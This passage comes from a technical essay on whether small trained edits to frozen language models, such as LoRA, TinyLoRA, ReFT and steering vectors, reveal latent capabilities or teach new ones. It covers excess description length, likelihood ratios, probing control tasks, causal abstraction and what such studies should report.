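With 13 trained numbers, supervised training raised the GSM8K score from 76% to only 83%, and with 120 it reached 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that worked solutions contain too much irrelevant information. Supervised training pushes the model to make every token of a solution more probable, including arbitrary choices of wording, and a tiny change is too small to store these. In reinforcement learning, the only outside information is whether each attempt was right. For a model that succeeds 76% of the time, each verdict contains about 0.8 bits, so four attempts provide about 3.2 bits per problem.

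Tan and colleagues measured how much information supervised training and reinforcement learning each stored in a LoRA of the same size in a small Qwen model. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy on three-digit addition. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while reinforcement learning stored about 57.

The data for another task contained planted secrets, such as a random two-digit code belonging to a made-up user. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in these codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so had few successful attempts to learn from.

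Reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to add facts that the model would never have produced itself, so its success is somewhat safer to interpret as elicitation. The comparison in TinyLoRA is less clear, because the supervised runs used solutions that the model hadn't written. Morris and colleagues note that training on a model's own solutions might work differently. Still, the 83% score can't be due to a lack of ability, because the same model reached 91% with the same number of trained parameters.

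### Counting bits instead of parameters

Excess description length (EDL) measures the information that training extracts from the examples, whatever the size of the trained change. Donoway and colleagues explain it with an example in which Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have the same one. Bob has the original model, the training program and all the questions, but not the answers.

1. Alice uses the model's current predictions to encode the first answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the code needs −log₂ p bits, which is also the model's loss on that answer.
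2. Bob decodes the answer using his identical copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on it and move on to the next answer.

By the end, Bob has an identical trained model. Alice has sent as many bits as the sum of the losses, each measured just before training on that example. Some of those bits would still be necessary with a perfect copy of the final model, because even that model doesn't predict every answer with certainty. EDL subtracts them:

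EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose four examples have losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is 0.5 bits. The losses add up to 5 bits, while four examples at the final test loss would add up to 2, so EDL is the difference, 3 bits. The model gave the first answer a probability of only 1/8 but had learned nearly everything it was going to learn after two examples, which is typical of elicitation.

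In a teaching case, the loss might stay high for longer. Suppose eight examples have losses of 3, 3, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 bits, and the final test loss is again 0.5. The losses add up to 16.5 bits, and subtracting 8 × 0.5 = 4 gives an EDL of 12.5 bits. Both models start with a loss of 3 bits and end at 0.5, so their scores before and after training might be the same.

The next table shows what happens if we stop training early. We use the loss on the next example as the test loss at the stopping point.

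| Examples | Elicitation, total EDL | Elicitation, per example | Teaching, total EDL | Teaching, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 1.56 |

In elicitation, EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, because later examples repeat what the model has already learned. In teaching, it rises at first. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a set of coupons. If a task has many components, each new example may cover one that earlier examples didn't, and the model can't do the task reliably until it has trained on most of them. After that, EDL per example falls in teaching too.

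A single yes-or-no answer can contribute several bits. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so if "yes" is correct, the example contributes 3 bits and identifies the rule. If the model can already apply all eight rules, one example is enough to select the right one.

### What EDL leaves out

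EDL measures only information that helps with new examples. Suppose the answers are 100 random coin flips. Encoding each answer takes 1 bit, and encoding a new flip with the final model still takes 1 bit. EDL is therefore 100 − 100 × 1 = 0 bits, even if the model has memorized all 100 answers.

Unlike EDL, a related quantity called regret includes the memorized answers. It subtracts the final model's loss on the training examples instead of its loss on new ones. After perfect memorization that loss is zero, so regret is 100 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that regret is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained parameters, using a code suited to the training method. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also treats the area between the learning curve and the final loss as the bits that describe the final model. Regret is therefore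 better for estimating how much information training might have stored, while EDL is better for estimating how much of it generalizes.

EDL also depends on how the training went. A learning rate that is too low keeps the early losses high and can make elicitation look like teaching. A poor starting point, such as LoReFT's original random values, has the same effect. If a poor starting point raised the first loss in the elicitation example from 3 bits to 6 and changed nothing else, EDL would double from 3 to 6, although the final model would be no better.

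Learning an answer format adds to EDL too, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer.

### Changing what the model already knows

*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion study, tests whether EDL tracks prior knowledge. In many cases of elicitation, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance. Reaching comparable performance by teaching took orders of magnitude more information. The tests covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, and used several model families.

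In their most informative experiments, Donoway and colleagues changed what a model knew before measuring EDL. In one example, they first taught a model multiplication written with an operator. This turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and reduced the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. EDL per example also changed from rising to falling. Because the researchers controlled the earlier training, they could attribute the change to prior knowledge rather than to differences in task difficulty. As a check, they shuffled the answers at random, and EDL fell to nearly zero.

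A skill that researchers have just taught a model may be unusually easy to bring out, as with the password-locked models. If a model instead picked up a skill from scattered texts during pretraining, the skill's EDL might fall between the two clear cases.

The companion study also uses EDL to predict when small trained changes will do worse than full fine-tuning. In elicitation, they did worse once EDL exceeded roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, while the threshold in teaching was above 1 bit per parameter. For a change with 1,000 trained parameters, these thresholds are about 10 to 100 bits in elicitation and more than 1,000 bits in teaching. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these thresholds is still an open question.

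### How much can one trained number hold?

A 16-bit number in a trained change usually stores far less than 16 bits. In their memorization experiments, Tan and colleagues found that LoRAs stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter in a very small model, while full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a limit of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even with 8-bit parameters.

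Where the trained parameters were placed mattered as much as how many there were. LoRAs with about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter in the MLPs but 2.03 in the attention layers. Trained vectors placed in front of the input stored 0.19 bits per parameter.

The memorization test with random tokens gives a rough figure for ReFT, which Tan and colleagues didn't measure. An edit with 4,097 trained numbers could recite about 128 tokens, which works out at just under half a bit per number. If that rate held for LoReFT's commonsense edits, they could store about a million bits, nearly three times as many as all the training answers contain. This is a crude extrapolation, and having room for the answers doesn't mean training stored them. LoReFT's good scores on new questions also can't come from memorized training answers alone.

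The capacity for this kind of storage comes from the trained numbers, not from anything the frozen model learned in pretraining. Tan and colleagues attached LoRAs to a model with random weights and found that they stored slightly more than LoRAs attached to a pretrained model, as long as training could also adjust a single number that scaled the outputs. Without that number, the random model couldn't make any prediction confidently enough.

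A large parameter count can also make elicitation look like teaching. Full fine-tuning on one worked solution can change every weight in a model with billions of parameters. But given the original model and the training program, the new weights contain no more information than that solution. The emoji chatbot, trained on ten short answers, is a smaller example.

### A few bits can still be new

Some of the secrets in the experiments by Tan and colleagues were random eight-digit identifiers, which contain 26.4 bits each. A model that hasn't seen an identifier has almost no chance of guessing it. When an identifier appeared 16 times in the supervised training data, the LoRA stored an average of 23.8 of its bits. In theory, eight such identifiers would nearly fit into TinyLoRA's 208 bits, and recalling them would not be a latent ability.

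Useful procedures can also be short. The rule "move the last digit to the front" takes 32 characters, or 256 bits before compression. A model that can already reorder digits could learn a new operation from about that much information. EDL alone can't distinguish selecting an existing skill from learning something new. An EDL of 3 bits could mean either that a model has picked out one of eight skills it already had or that it has learned which of eight codes opens a lock.

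We can distinguish them by asking how much information the task would require without the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. They then define the information a model θ contains about the task T as

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

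where C(T) is the complexity without the model and C(T | θ) is the complexity for a program that can use it. A random eight-digit identifier takes about 26 bits either way, so the difference is about zero. For grade-school maths, C(T) is presumably enormous, because a program that starts from nothing would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic.

The program can be very short when it has access to a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that 4,358 bits were enough to raise Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6% without adaptation. The bit count includes their script and its compressed contents, but not standard software libraries. The shortest successful programs generally contained prompts, longer ones contained training examples, and the longest contained trained parameters. Storing a LoRA therefore often takes more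 bits than are needed to adapt a model to a task.

They also repeated the test on Olmo3-7B with random weights, where the best program they found reached 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. This supports the view that pretraining supplied most of what the task requires. The small size of a successful program couldn't establish that alone. All their program lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can prove in general that a shorter program doesn't exist. For the same reason, they couldn't estimate C(T), so the quantity their formula clearly defines can't yet be measured.

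The results of Vergara-Browne and colleagues also help explain how 13 numbers could be enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained extensively after pretraining. For models at that stage, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the scores, while the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach the best score on GSM8K. The earlier training had already made the ability mostly accessible, so TinyLoRA had little left to add.

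### Applying EDL to ReFT

Nobody appears to have published an EDL measurement for ReFT, though the formula allows one. EDL uses only the losses during training and on new examples, so it applies whether the trained parameters belong to a LoRA or to an intervention on hidden representations.

The commonsense experiment with LoReFT would be a good place to measure EDL because it used supervised training on a fixed set of answers. A researcher would need to record the loss on every example during the first of the six passes through the training data, and the final model's loss on new questions. The reasoning vectors and TinyLoRA's best results are harder to measure because both come from reinforcement learning, and Donoway and colleagues have so far developed EDL only for supervised training.

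## Which feature of an intervention makes its success evidence of a latent capability?

The most informative feature of an intervention is how rarely the same procedure succeeds on models that lack the ability. A small budget, success on tasks unlike the training examples, and failure on well-chosen control models are much better evidence of this than unchanged weights or a small number of edited positions, from which we can infer little.

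### Comparing two chances of success

Success is evidence of a latent ability to the degree that it is likelier if the ability is latent than if it is absent. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

ratio = P(success if latent) / P(success if absent)

Multiplying the odds before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds after a success. The next table uses invented numbers, with the ability equally likely to be latent or absent before the experiment.

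| Procedure (invented numbers) | Success if latent | Success if absent | Ratio | Chance of latent ability after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long training, many examples | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Brief training, few examples | 0.7 | 0.05 | 14 | 93% | 24% |

Success after brief training is strong evidence that an ability was latent, even though brief training fails to bring out three in ten latent abilities. Long training brings out latent abilities more often, but its success is weak evidence because it often works by teaching the model the ability.

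A failure to elicit an ability is slightly more informative after long training than after short training. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has reason to train extensively, as Hofstätter and colleagues recommend, while a researcher who wants to show that an ability was latent has reason to train less.

The starting probability matters too. If the ability had a 10% chance of being latent beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 14 would raise that to 61%, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 14%.

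### The best case for unchanged weights

A frozen model is, in an ordinary sense, still the same model, because each layer performs the same calculation as before on whatever input it receives, and deleting the edit restores the original outputs. Researchers also know exactly where the edit is, so they can remove parts of it or replace it with something simpler, as Sinii and colleagues did when they swapped a trained vector for the word "To". Such experiments are much harder after full fine-tuning, which spreads the change over billions of weights.

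Ostermann and colleagues compare ways of adapting a model by function, using eight criteria that include reliability, reversibility and specificity (changing one behaviour without disturbing others), and conclude that steering is a distinct kind of adaptation. In their view, updating the weights suits broad and lasting changes, prompting suits quick experiments, and steering suits temporary or context-specific changes. They rate steering above LoRA for specificity, but call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

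This is a reasonable case for putting steering in its own category, but none of the eight criteria concerns where a new behaviour comes from. Ostermann and colleagues define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, and they treat the mechanism as secondary. An edit can satisfy this definition whether it teaches a new capability or elicits an existing one. LoRA also gets the same reversibility rating as steering.

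One difference in their ratings bears on the evidence. Vectors computed from activations get a good rating for efficient use of data and computing, while trained steering methods, including ReFT, get a mixed one.

Freezing the weights makes success stronger evidence of a latent capability only if it makes success less likely in a model that lacks the capability. Success can be less likely when the edit to the model's representations is very limited, but that is due to the limit on the edit rather than the frozen weights. A large trained edit might succeed in models without the capability nearly as often as fine-tuning does.

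### Revealing an ability or changing the model

Philosophers distinguish revealing an object's disposition from altering the object. A vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, and unwrapping it reveals the fragility that the wrap masked. A rubber ball isn't fragile, but cooling it in liquid nitrogen makes it fragile, so it shatters if dropped. If it warms up first, it bounces again.

The ball is a problem for the argument that unchanged weights show a capability was already latent. Cooling the ball doesn't change what it is made of, and the effect is fully reversible, yet the ball wasn't fragile before it was cooled.

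In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply the idea of masking to language models. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the filtered system couldn't produce one, but the model inside would keep its general ability to do so. They identify a model by its parameters and architecture, and treat the prompt, sampling method and similar settings as background conditions. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

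The part about attempts rules out coincidences. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't done the addition. A researcher can check by changing 23 to 24, which should change the output if the model is adding, and by replacing "+" with "plus", which shouldn't.

Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a different model, whose success doesn't directly count as the original's. But even though the weights have changed, they accept that success as indirect evidence about the original if the fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training.

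A LoReFT module has its own parameters and adds a step to the architecture, so by the same criterion a model with the module attached is also a different model. Someone could object that a trained vector is more like a strange prompt, and therefore a background condition. The check with altered numbers and wording can't settle this, because even if training had stored a method of addition in the module, the output would still depend on the numbers and not on the wording.

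Abilities are also harder to classify than fragility. The philosopher Victoria McGeer distinguishes the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, from the habits and skills of agents. Skills often have several parts, and someone can have most of them without having the whole skill. For example, a Spanish speaker may learn to read Portuguese in a few weeks. The lessons teach them something new, but they rely mostly on their Spanish, so it would be misleading to call their ability to read Portuguese before the lessons either latent or absent. A trained edit could likewise supply one missing step of a procedure that the model otherwise has.

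### Is the model plus the module the system under test?

The relevant feature depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, anyone will be able to attach a module to the model, so the combined system is the right one to test. The amount of data, computing and skill needed to build that system then matters most. Whether the module elicits a capability or teaches it matters less, except as a guide to how much of these is needed.

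If users can reach the model only through a chat window, they can change the prompt but can't insert a vector. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's general abilities from those it has in a particular deployment. Success with a module that no user can attach is poor evidence of the model's abilities in that deployment.

When a researcher uses a module to find out what a model learned in its original training, the model is the only thing being tested and the module is a measuring instrument. The researcher therefore has to show that the module isn't producing the result itself.

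### Positions and budgets

Editing one token position is enough to insert new content, so editing fewer positions doesn't reliably make an intervention less likely to succeed on a model that lacks the ability. It can also make the intervention too weak to bring out an ability the model already has. Success with fewer edited positions could therefore be either stronger or weaker evidence of a latent capability.

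A limit on how much information an intervention can carry is easier to interpret, because a small change can't contain a large ability. It can still contain a short rule or code, so the effect on the ratio depends on how much information the task would require without the model.

Training on a small number of examples imposes a similar limit. Excess description length measures how much information training extracted from those examples, though Donoway and colleagues note that it measures predictive information rather than meaning.

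Trying many settings can also weaken the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one setting has a 70% chance of success if the ability is latent and a 1% chance if it is absent. Success is then 70 times as likely if the ability is latent. If a researcher tries 100 settings and reports the best, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success without the ability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A reported success is then at most about 1.6 times as likely if the ability is latent. Testing the best setting once on new questions removes much of this luck.

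### Transfer beyond the training task

Transfer to a new task is strong evidence of a latent capability when the task requires knowledge that the training examples couldn't have supplied. For example, training on code unlocked mathematics in the password-locked models. The new task should also use a different answer format, so that a formatting habit can't explain the success.

Success on several tasks is weaker evidence than it may seem. We can multiply the likelihood ratios of three tests, say 5 each, to get 125 only if the results are independent once we know whether the ability is latent. If one formatting habit caused all three successes, the combined ratio could still be 5.

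### Failure on a control model

The most direct way to estimate the chance of success without the ability is to run the same procedure on models that lack it. Suppose it succeeds on 14 of 20 models in which researchers have hidden the ability, and on 1 of 20 comparable models without it. The estimated ratio of the two success rates is 0.7 / 0.05, or 14. But a few control runs aren't enough to support a ratio that large, because one success in 20 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%, which would reduce the ratio to about 3.

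The choice of control model matters just as much. A network with random weights is easy to make, but it lacks grammar and general knowledge as well as the ability in question. If an edit fails on it, we learn only that the edit needs something from pretraining, which might be only the ability to read the question. Success is more informative. Williams and colleagues trained biases in random networks and showed how much a trained addition can achieve without any existing skill.

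A better control would be a model that had the same training, except for material related to the ability, and that matches the original on other tests. Training such a model takes a lot of compute if the model is large. It takes less compute to keep the original model and change the task into one that it can't already know how to do.

### What probing researchers learned

Researchers developed this kind of control for probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text, such as each word's part of speech, from a frozen model's hidden representations. Many researchers took a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the representations encode grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe might instead have learned the grammar itself. If the representations preserve the input, a powerful enough probe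 with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

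| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, so only the control task shows how easily the largest could have learned them without help from the model. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for parts of speech. But it substantially lowered accuracy on the real labels in a harder task, identifying which word each word depends on grammatically. Limiting the training data can therefore keep a probe from finding information that is present, as well as from learning the task itself.

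Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort behind a probe's score by counting the bits needed to transmit all the tags to someone who has the representations, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. One of their two methods uses the same sequential encoding as excess description length. For ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took about 85,000 bits and the random ones about 470,000.

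For the word embedding layer below it, accuracy was misleadingly higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The real tags still took fewer bits, 163,000 compared with 267,000 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov also argue that limiting a probe's size and limiting its training data both indirectly measure the strength of the regularity that connects the representations to the labels. Their two methods, one based on each limit, gave similar results. This is a reason to consider a ReFT edit's parameters and training examples together.

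Changing the model instead of the labels made a smaller difference. In a separate set of part-of-speech tests, ELMo's first layer needed about 209,000 bits, and a version with random weights above the word embeddings needed 273,000. That is an increase of less than a third, whereas random labels had increased the number of bits more than fivefold. The strength of the evidence can therefore depend heavily on the control.

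The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting*, trained prefixes scored about 94% on real part-of-speech tags and 74% on random ones. Judged by that gap, they were the least selective probe in the study, although its other tests suggested they were the most selective.

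The researchers therefore questioned whether only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the probe alone were responsible, it should be able to learn the labels from any representations. A pretrained model may help with an arbitrary task simply by making words easy to tell apart.

### Control tasks for trained edits

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) extended control tasks from probes to trained interventions. It used distributed alignment search, the method that LoReFT grew out of, to train a single direction in frozen models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Swapping values along that direction was supposed to change a grammatical choice, such as making the model prefer "are" to "is" after "The author near the senators".

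The swap shifted the odds between the two words much more with the trained direction than with a direction computed as a difference of averages. On the largest model, the trained direction scored 9.95 on a logarithmic scale and the computed one 2.91. The researchers then replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones, so in a pronoun task "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". The trained direction worked well on these too. After subtracting these control scores, the trained direction scored 2.48 and the computed one 2.85. The trained direction also had an effect in newly initialized models.

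This control may subtract too much, because it changes the output words but keeps the groups, so the model's real distinction between masculine and feminine can still help it choose between "dog" and "give". Even so, a researcher with only the original scores would have greatly overestimated what the trained direction revealed about the model.

Controls can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, so they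 were detecting more than position.

### When the edit can do the work itself

Research on causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search, faces a similar problem. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's hidden representations into the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

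Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden representations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden representation leads to each possible output.
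4. The network has enough suitably ordered neurons to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this is possible. A sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the hidden representation, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce a representation that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

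The researchers tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Non-linear maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

Restricting the form of a trained edit and testing it on new data both made its success more informative in an experiment on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer non-linear map worked almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began, so its success wasn't evidence that the model had learned the task. The success of a linear map roughly followed the model's own progress. The non-linear map did poorly when the test sentences used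 names absent from its training data.

LoReFT's edit is linear at each site, which gives some protection against false matches but doesn't rule them out. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the researcher expected to find. A more flexible map could make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. According to the paper, a false match doesn't prove the expected variable is absent, since the model might represent it non-linearly.

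*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its tests can't fully rule out maps that pass only because they are complicated enough. Intervening on several variables at once helps, because it can expose interactions that single-variable tests miss.

### What a study should report

A study that presents a trained edit's success as evidence of a latent ability should report:

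- **The model's best score without the edit.** This means trying solved examples in the prompt, several attempts per question and a grader that accepts any clear answer.
- **The system under test.** The study should state whether its claim concerns the original model or the model with the edit attached, and who could realistically build the combined system.
- **The edit.** Readers need its formula, layers and token positions, and whether it depends on the input.
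- **The whole budget.** This includes the trained parameters and their precision, the examples, the gradient steps and every setting tried, including those that failed. Supervised studies can add the excess description length.
- **Results on control models.** The study should explain what each model lacks and how researchers know, then give the number of runs and successes. Each control should get the same budget and search as the main experiment.
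- **Results on control tasks.** Random labels test how much the edit can memorize, and other controls should target the likeliest shortcuts, such as answer format or position.
- **Transfer.** At least one test should require knowledge that the training examples don't contain and use a different answer format.
- **The likelihood ratio, with a range.** Researchers should decide what counts as success before they train the edit. They also need results from models known to have the ability, because a procedure that fails on every control may simply be too weak to bring out anything.
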